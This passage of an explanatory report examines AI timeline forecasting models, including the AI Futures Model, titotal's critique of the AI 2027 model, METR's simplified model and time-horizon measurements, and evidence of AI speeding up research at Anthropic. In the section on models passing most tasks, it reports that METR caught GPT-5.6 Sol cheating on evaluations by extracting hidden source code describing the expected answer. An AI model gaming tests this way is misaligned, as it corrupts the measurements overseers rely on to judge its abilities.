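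- the value gap, or how many times more valuable a top researcher's chosen experiments are than a median researcher's;
- the taste slope, or how fast AI's taste rises, in human SDs, as effective compute grows;
- β, or how quickly research gets harder.

The value gap and the taste slope together determine m, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With compute fixed, T is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the research equation gives

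(1/S)·dS/dt ∝ S^(m−β)

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than research gets harder, so b is below 1 and progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β corresponds to r, the returns to research.

At the median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. This gives b = 1.21, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and taste alone cannot sustain an acceleration. But successive doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% b is below 0.7, which is about the median in the group's older AI 2027 model. The formula doesn't allow b below 0.5, but even at a constant 0.5, uplift becomes infinite after twice the length of the first doubling.

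The taste slope is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because there is no long record of AI research taste. The group instead looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. These data can suggest a plausible speed, but research taste may improve more slowly than skills with plentiful examples and quick feedback. The estimate also has to apply to AI with better taste than the best humans, a range the historical data don't cover.

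Small changes in these estimates can reverse the median result. The table uses later estimates from three members of the group in the equations above, with β kept at its December median. It shows how the estimates of research taste change the loop, not anyone's full forecast.

| Estimates | Taste slope | Value gap | Doubling ratio, b | Time for ten doublings, in lengths of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
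| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 | 27 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 | 14 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | about 4 | 0.89 | 6 |

With a value gap of 4, acceleration begins at a taste slope of about 2.5. Lifland's estimate is just below that and Kokotajlo's is above it. In a comment on their forecasts, the AI Futures Project gave the taste slope as the biggest reason the two disagree about the period after automated coding.

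### Growing compute

With compute fixed, a doubling ratio of 1.2 means that progress keeps slowing. In the full model compute grows, which helps in two ways. The company can run more experiments, and it can train larger models that have better taste. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that coding labour is plentiful and the company's total compute, C, limits its experiments. Then

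(1/S)·dS/dt ∝ C^(0.65+m)·S^(m−β)

At the median values, the exponent on compute is about 0.9 and the exponent on software efficiency is −0.07. More compute therefore speeds up software progress strongly, while the growing difficulty of research slows it only slightly. In this calculation, progress accelerates until software efficiency doubles about 13 times for each doubling of compute. The estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply that software efficiency and compute now grow at fairly similar rates, so progress has a lot of room to accelerate before the upper limit on intelligence takes effect.

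If a shortage of investment or electricity stops the supply of chips from growing soon after AI takes over research, a simulation with b above 1 can stall, delaying superintelligence until more compute is available. Some of the group's runs stall this way, while others go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months.

The AI Futures Project found that its new model produces faster transitions than its older one at the same value of b. Automated coding contributes to this, but growing compute appeared to be the main cause in a brief investigation. The group has not studied the question in depth.

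### From automated coding to superintelligence

Under Lifland's December parameters, 26% of simulations go from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. The median simulation takes about five years. Improvements in research taste alone make progress accelerate (a "taste-only singularity") in 38% of simulations, so at least 5% of all simulations reach superintelligence within three years without one.

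Fast transitions are more common when automated coding arrives early. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a doubling ratio below the older model's median, compared with 17% of all runs. The superhuman coder is a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Part of this link comes from parameters that strengthen automation both before and after the milestone. The model also includes a correlation between progress in coding and progress in research taste. Kokotajlo is unsure that the link is right, because a later automated coder would arrive in a world with much more compute, which could make the next steps faster.

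The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The AI Futures Project thinks the model therefore underestimates the probability of a transition taking less than ten years, and both main forecasters adjust its output towards faster transitions. Other omitted factors could slow the transition. For example, the equations treat compute as the main limit on experiments, but some research steps must happen in sequence however many chips are available.

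Kokotajlo considers this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less for the speed of the transition than for the date of automated coding. He expects little evidence about the transition to arrive within a year, and thinks that for now it matters more to settle which equations are right than to improve the parameter values. The reported percentages leave out most of the uncertainty about the equations. Some simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, and the group acknowledges that the model is more likely to diverge from reality the further ahead it runs.

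### The forecast updates of 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. These are personal forecasts, which start from the model and include each author's adjustments. By August the dates had moved only slightly earlier again, although the group had made larger changes to its methods.

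| Update | Change | Origin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | METR's revised time horizons and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data | Earlier coding |
| April | Horizon doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Parameter, revised largely because of the data | Earlier coding |
| April | Required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo) | Parameter, revised by judgement | Earlier coding |
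| August | Coding uplift and revenue added as ways to date the automated coder | New methods and data | Similar dates |
| August | Taste slope and value gap raised (Lifland) | Parameters, revised after a new test | Faster transition |
| August | Training time for new models included | New equations | Slower transition |

A simple calculation suggests how much the two April parameters matter. Suppose that AI starts with an 80% time horizon of one hour, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. On an exponential trend, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 means AI reaches a three-year horizon 19 months sooner. Reducing the required horizon from three years to one brings that date forward by another six months. The doubling time has the larger effect in this example and is better supported by evidence, whereas Kokotajlo cut the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

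#### Uplift and revenue

By August, the AI Futures Project had come to regard its dependence on time horizons as a serious weakness. Its preferred alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If u is uplift, the simplest version assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals of d months. The time until an automated coder is then

d·log₂((u_AC − 1)/(u_now − 1))

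where u_AC is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Counted from mid-August 2026, they give May 2028. The next table varies the present uplift and the doubling time, with the required uplift kept at 20.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
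| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The two lowest values come from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR believed the study underestimated the uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The highest value comes from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. Moving from the bottom of METR's range to the Anthropic figure brings the automated coder forward by about two and a half years at the slower doubling rate, so uncertainty about AI's usefulness today matters as much as uncertainty about its growth.

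The doubling time has weak support too. Anthropic's staff surveys show uplift (u) rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that u − 1 doubled every two months. Part of this growth could come from comparing different statistics and different groups of people, since the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher thought progress was slower.

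In comments on the AI Futures Project's August update, one reader objected that uplift multiplies human work, so even a very large speed-up does not show that AI could manage without programmers. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, which makes uplift a reasonable measure of how close it is to doing everything. That argument depends on the remaining tasks being much like those AI already does. Uplift would mislead if people still had to do a few tasks, such as deciding what a program should do, long after AI had taken over the rest.

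The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to AI capability. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an automated coder. The main weakness is that revenue can rise for reasons other than capability, such as a company devoting more of its chips to serving customers.

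All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share projections of compute and research progress, and the same people chose the parameters. The group says it mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing them, but admits it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

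#### Research taste and training time

In August, Lifland raised his taste slope and value gap because of preliminary results from P-Zero Research's evaluation of AI research taste. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. These results are more direct evidence about research taste than progress on unrelated tests, but much of research taste concerns questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

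A change to the equations had the opposite effect, making very fast transitions less likely. Earlier versions let a software improvement increase AI's abilities without allowing for the time needed to train a new model. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run. It also dropped an assumption that present progress matches what people would achieve without AI. As AI began to speed up research, this assumption would have made the automated coder arrive too early in the model.

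#### The latest dates

In the same comments, a reader copied Kokotajlo's August results from the model's website. His uplift-based version, to which he gives about half the weight, has a median of October 2027 for the automated coder (80% range November 2026 to May 2031) and November 2028 for a superhuman researcher (80% range April 2027 to September 2036). This version gives an earlier date for the automated coder than the three-parameter calculation, partly because uplift grows faster as AI approaches full automation of coding.

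After his own adjustments, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is November 2028, one month before his median for a superhuman researcher. This puts general expertise first, which reverses the usual order. Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He considers those figures too confident and lowers them to 60% and 80%.

As of 2 October 2026, the August forecasts were the latest on the AI Futures Project's list of posts. They assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about this. Some of its forecasters had assumed it, while the documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns. If governments or companies deliberately slowed development, the actual dates would therefore be later than these forecasts, but that wouldn't show that the model's technical assumptions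 were wrong.

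## How forecasts change when the model's equations change

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced a simpler model that the same group had published in April with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Both models forecast when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Comparing them shows unusually clearly how much the equations matter, because the same forecasters applied both models to the same milestone only eight months apart.

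### Five years between two models

The simpler of the older model's two versions extended METR's time horizons until they reached the length required for a superhuman coder, then shortened the remaining time to account for AI's help with research. With Lifland's median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth of time horizons, it gave January 2027. The new model, also with his median parameters, gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference among four changes.

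| Change | Type of change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | Parameters | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | Equations, and a coding error | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | Projected inputs | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input to research | Equations | about 1 year |

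Changes to the equations, including the coding error, account for about three years of the five-year delay. New measurements account for much less, with about 0.6 years coming from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters had predicted.

Part of the two-year delay comes from diminishing returns, which the older model left out by accident. Suppose software efficiency triples every year and AI then permanently doubles research effort. In the older model, the pace of progress also doubles permanently, so after ten years software is ten years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In the newer research equation, with β at the group's median of 0.315, the same doubling of effort never puts software more than about two years ahead.

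The older model also assumed that AI would greatly speed up research well before it became a superhuman coder. About half of this overestimate came from the coding error and half from a formula that the group now considers too optimistic.

The new data and revised parameters in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone, by about a year and a half. That shift was half as large as the one from the new equations and went in the opposite direction.

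A date calculated from median parameters differs from a median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes both from the modal year, which is the most likely one. In April 2025 the group's modal year for AGI was 2027, but its members' medians were later. Several newspapers compared that modal year with the new model's median-parameter result and so misstated how far the group had changed its mind. Lifland's forecast moved about half as far as the model's. He had put the superhuman coder in 2030 because he expected the older model to contain mistakes. In December he put the automated coder in mid-2032.

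The new equations also changed the forecast for the period after the superhuman coder. The older model held compute fixed, so progress after that point tended either to accelerate sharply or to stall. The new model lets compute grow, which makes both extremes less likely. Its median transition to superintelligence is longer, but it gives a 38% chance that the transition will be at least as fast as the older model's median.

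### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the older model. One target was its faster-than-exponential curve, to which Lifland gave a 45% weight. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling ratio b was 0.9. If the first doubling takes t₁ months, n doublings take

t₁·(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b)

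If each doubling of the time horizon takes a fraction b of the time the previous one took, the total time for n doublings approaches t₁/(1 − b) as n grows, where t₁ is the time the first doubling takes. With t₁ = 4.5 months and b = 0.9, the horizon in the model becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that even an AI with a starting horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder on almost the same schedule.

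The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the calculation but argues against lowering the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time. The table shows how long each approach takes, without any help from AI, to reach a horizon of ten working years of 2,000 hours each.

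| Starting horizon | Exponential | Faster than exponential, first doubling fixed | Faster than exponential, first doubling adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 minute | 7.6 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years | about 160 years |

The adjustment removes the absurd result only if the modeller changes two parameters together. The older model set the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes. titotal wanted a range instead, but the group replied that this would make little difference. The group is right for small errors. Halving the starting horizon delays the result by less than a month if the modeller keeps the first doubling fixed, and by five months if the modeller adjusts it.

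#### Running the model backwards

titotal also tested the model by running it into the past. The faster-than-exponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and the calculated effect of AI on research was impossible. It fell below 1, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed researchers down.

The cause was the coding error. The model began with AI making research 1.1 times as fast and ended, at the superhuman coder, with 8.5 times. Between these points the code interpolated the whole multiplier on a logarithmic scale, while Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1. Halfway to the milestone the two methods give

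√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

Correcting this formula delayed the median by nine months. The group also made corrections suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid both critics $500 but rejected titotal's description of the model as "bad", since the model still assigned a substantial probability to 2027.

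After the correction, the faster-than-exponential curve fitted past data much better and the exponential curve fitted worse. The group says the good fit was partly luck, because it had not tested the model on past data before publication. It also gives such tests limited weight, because the measurements are few and noisy and come from three different sets of tasks.

Even a good fit would not have shown that the model's curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and they matched it almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The group agreed with this point. Running a model backwards can expose a coding mistake, but these data are too sparse to identify the right curve.

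#### Arguments for the faster curve

Past data cannot show which curve is right, so the argument for the faster one is mainly conceptual. The group argues that long tasks depend heavily on planning, breaking a project into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. Later doublings should therefore require less progress than earlier ones. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples, and examples of year-long projects are much scarcer than tutorials for short tasks.

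Lifland tried to estimate b from his own experience of programming, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. He got about 0.93 by comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing tasks that take weeks with tasks that take years. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, the horizon becomes infinite after six and a half years if b is 0.93 and after 18 months if it is 0.7. He chose 0.92 for the new model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly. Estimating b without looking at the forecast guards against picking a value for the result it gives, but the estimate still rests on one programmer's intuition.

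titotal found a problem in the presentation too. A widely shared graph of rising time horizons, which accompanied *AI 2027*, did not come from the timelines model. Members of the project had pointed to new AI results near the curve as weak evidence for their forecast. The group apologised and later found that the graph contained a separate error, which made growth in 2025 too fast. It argues that the real model, with its lower horizons for 2025, would have made the new results look more favourable to early dates. Even so, readers could not have used the graph to judge the model's equations.

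titotal and Lifland disagree most about what such a model is for. titotal thinks people should not base major decisions on a model without strong theory or successful tests behind it, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that decisions such as whether to attend law school depend on when AGI will arrive, so people who refuse to estimate a date still assume one when they decide. He thinks a flawed model plus judgement is better than judgement alone. The corrections give both sides some support. By the group's own account, the published date was off by more than two years, but outsiders could find the mistakes only because the group had published its code.

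### Exponential growth in the newer model

The choice of curve matters even more in the newer model, where switching to exponential growth delays Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential forecast is 2030. In the older model, with Lifland's parameters, the same switch delayed the superhuman coder by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028.

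The two comparisons use different forecasters' parameters and slightly different milestones, so the equations may not explain the whole gap. Some difference is still expected, because early automation sped up research much more in the older model, so any extra progress that the exponential curve required took less time.

Kokotajlo himself doubts that he should have kept the other parameters fixed. A new equation can change what a parameter means even if its value stays the same. On his usual interpretation, an AI has a one-month horizon if it is a better choice than a human for coding tasks shorter than a month and a worse choice for longer ones. He expects the horizon to become infinite on this interpretation, which exponential growth never allows. Anyone who insists on exponential growth therefore needs another interpretation, and the horizon required for an automated coder may change with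 it.

### METR's simplified model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model in February 2026 that avoids time horizons altogether. He considered the AI Futures Model far too sensitive to the shape of their growth. His version has eight parameters instead of 33 and two main equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E_half))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The first equation adds compute to the research equation from growth theory. People do only the tasks AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI automates half the tasks, and a hundred times as many when it automates 99%.

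In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and E_half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of all tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The share of tasks that AI can automate approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| β, how quickly research gets harder | 0.3 to 1 |
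| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns to research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

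In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of that year). Most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, drawn from other models and conversations, and puts little weight on the exact date.

The results depend most on β and 1/v. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, but about 240 million times as much if 1/v is 4.2. Labour's share, α, matters much less. If α is between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, having a hundred times as many people on each remaining task speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6 to 5. Compute, which grows on a preset path, contributes more.

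#### What the agreement shows

METR's date of 2032 is close to the AI Futures Model's December 2031, and Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement shows that a model can produce a date in the early 2030s without faster-than-exponential time horizons or a separate measure of research taste. Kwa intended several of his simplifications, such as preventing full automation, to make the date later, which strengthens this conclusion.

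However, the two models share their most important assumptions. Both use the same basic equation for research, make automation an S-shaped function of effective compute, and project compute in nearly the same way after 2030. If more effective compute does not help automate real research tasks, both dates are too early. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if the second model had started from different data or a different theory of progress.

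The milestones also differ, since METR's covers 99% of AI research, while a superhuman coder has to do all the coding but need not choose good experiments. Some differences between the equations cancel out. In METR's model, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, which delays automation, but compute and labour can replace each other more easily, which brings it forward. Kwa thinks the second difference matters little, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. The choice of equation can be decisive when the ratio changes by more than that.

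The agreement is almost no evidence about superintelligence, because METR's model stops at a superhuman researcher. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model would put that milestone before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He reached this view by trying variations on the AI Futures Model, so it has not been tested against very different equations.

### Changing one parameter at a time

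The usual sensitivity analysis changes one parameter and keeps the rest at their central values. It is easy to understand, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on another. The formula for time horizons provides a simple example. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed to reach the required horizon is:

| Required horizon | Faster than exponential (b = 0.9) | Exponential (b = 1) |
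|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 100 years | 3.3 years | 7.4 years |

Starting from the top-left cell, raising the required horizon alone delays the forecast by 0.9 years, and changing the curve alone delays it by 1.2 years. Making both changes delays it by five years, although the separate delays add up to only about two, because a long required horizon matters much more when doublings do not get shorter.

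METR's analysis partly avoids this problem by drawing the other parameters from their distributions while it varies one, but its chart still averages over their combinations. With β at 0.9, the median date is only 2034, and slow automation does not delay it to 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6. Kwa concludes that dates later than 2036 require high values of both β and 1/v, a combination that single-parameter charts do not show.

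A Monte Carlo simulation includes such combinations, but the modeller has to specify which parameters move together. METR draws its main parameters independently. If research gets harder quickly in the same worlds where automation spreads slowly, its simulations understate the probability of late dates. The group's reply about starting horizons raises the same issue. A simulation that drew the starting horizon and the first doubling time independently would include many pairs that the group considers impossible.

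Testing too narrow a range of values can also hide a problem. The other version of the *AI 2027* model began by estimating when AI would match the best human score, about 1.5, on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The group assumed that AI scores would level off at about 2.0. Moving this ceiling by 0.25 in either direction changed the date by around half a year, so the group described its effect as small. But the group had tested only ceilings above the human score, and titotal replied that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The newer model doesn't use RE-Bench.

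The older timelines model had no parameter for diminishing returns, so varying its other parameters would have moved the forecast dates without revealing the omission. Finding such a mistake requires different equations or a comparison with evidence from outside the model. titotal's backward run was such a comparison, but Kwa doubts that one would work for his own model. AI automated very little research before 2025, so there is hardly any past automation to test the equations against.

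## What measured AI progress says about the growth parameters

Newer data fill part of the gap that Kwa found in the historical record. Evaluators and AI companies have published figures on four things a forecaster needs to know: how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, how much of the improvement comes from better software, and how much AI contributes to its own development. Some of these figures are much firmer than others.

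### The period behind the trend

In its January update, METR (2026) enlarged its set of timed tasks from 170 to 228, remeasured 14 models and fitted exponential curves to three periods. The last column of the table applies the new doubling times to an illustrative case in which an AI's time horizon must grow from three hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | From 3 to 167 hours |
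|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 3.1 years |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 2.1 years |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

Extrapolating the same series therefore gives a one-month horizon in either 1.4 or 3.1 years, depending only on where the fit begins. A horizon of one working year, the length Kokotajlo requires for an automated coder, would follow in 2.3 or 5 years from now.

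Neither end of the range is obviously right. The fit to the long period uses more models but assumes a constant rate for almost seven years. The fit to the short period captures recent changes but uses few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it, though it gives one of 107 to 161 days for the fit since 2023. Doubling times would shrink as the period gets shorter if the curve were faster than exponential, but also if the pace had changed just once, in 2024, and that change might not last.

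Changing the tasks also made growth since 2023 look steeper, because the new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%.

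The trend is more robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the horizons by that factor and leaves their growth rate unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months at the rates in the table. That is much less than the difference between the fitting periods. METR may have had stronger testers on its harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

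### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR does not observe a time horizon directly. It fits a curve to an AI's successes and failures. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained the calculation, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/s), so it is much shorter than the 50% horizon when s is small.

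The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail even those. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. A penalty term in METR's software had mistakenly made every curve even shallower. Correcting this on 3 March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The note tests many other reasonable analytical choices. Their effects are largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any model at the time.

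| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected calculation | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The formula can behave oddly. In the second row, improving the AI's record on easy tasks reduces its measured horizon by a quarter, because the curve is no longer fitted to failures on those tasks.

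The private tasks give a lower figure because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

Noise in the task lengths is harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks are probably among the longest only because someone overestimated them, and these inflate the horizons of the strongest AI. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the data, recorded how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is so uncertain that METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

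Replacing the highest figure in the table with the lowest would delay a forecast by 1.2 doublings, about as much as ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Its confidence intervals, which account for task selection, often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

### When models pass most of the tasks

The strongest models now fail too few of METR's older tasks for those tasks to show the limits of their ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take over 30 hours. METR timed people on five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. With so little data on long tasks, a model's estimated time horizon depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion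 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

When models cheat, their results are harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

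METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

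These judgement tasks are relevant to research taste. The weaker results on open-ended work suggest that Claude Opus 5's success on P-Zero Research's checkable tasks may overstate AI's current research taste. One round of testing cannot measure how fast taste is improving, which is the parameter the AI Futures Model needs.

Even a precise time horizon would describe only a particular kind of work. METR's older tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR timed knew about as much of the background as a new employee would. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human testers as a very small and biased sample.

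### The capability index and software efficiency

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI progress without using human working time. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among models METR tested, a gain of about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo currently estimates, AI would gain about 15 points a year.

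This figure allows a rough estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, so a gain of 15 points a year requires effective compute to grow tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and investment together account for growth of 3.75 times a year, which leaves about 2.7 times a year for software. Most direct estimates of software progress are somewhat higher.

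| Estimate of software efficiency | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's starting rate | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Main figure of both Genewein and Cunningham | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Kwa's model, January 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite | 10 times | 3.6 months |

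The choice between these rates can halve the forecast length of a transition. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap between Davidson's two thresholds takes five years at the lowest rate of software progress and two and a half at the highest.

Estimates of software efficiency depend on the test researchers use and on the size of the training runs. No direct measurement separates software from everything else that improves a model, such as better training data.

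Measured progress has also sped up more in some fields than in others. Epoch AI found acceleration in three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and so developers can train AI by trial and error. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A forecaster who applies the faster rate to all cognitive tasks assumes that the acceleration will spread to other fields.

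Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Showing that AI is improving faster than before requires a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, progress may accelerate on one index but not on another. The objection is weaker against models that convert an index into something observable, such as the share of tasks AI can do, but the conversion adds another uncertain parameter.

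### Faster research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

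The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but with great uncertainty.

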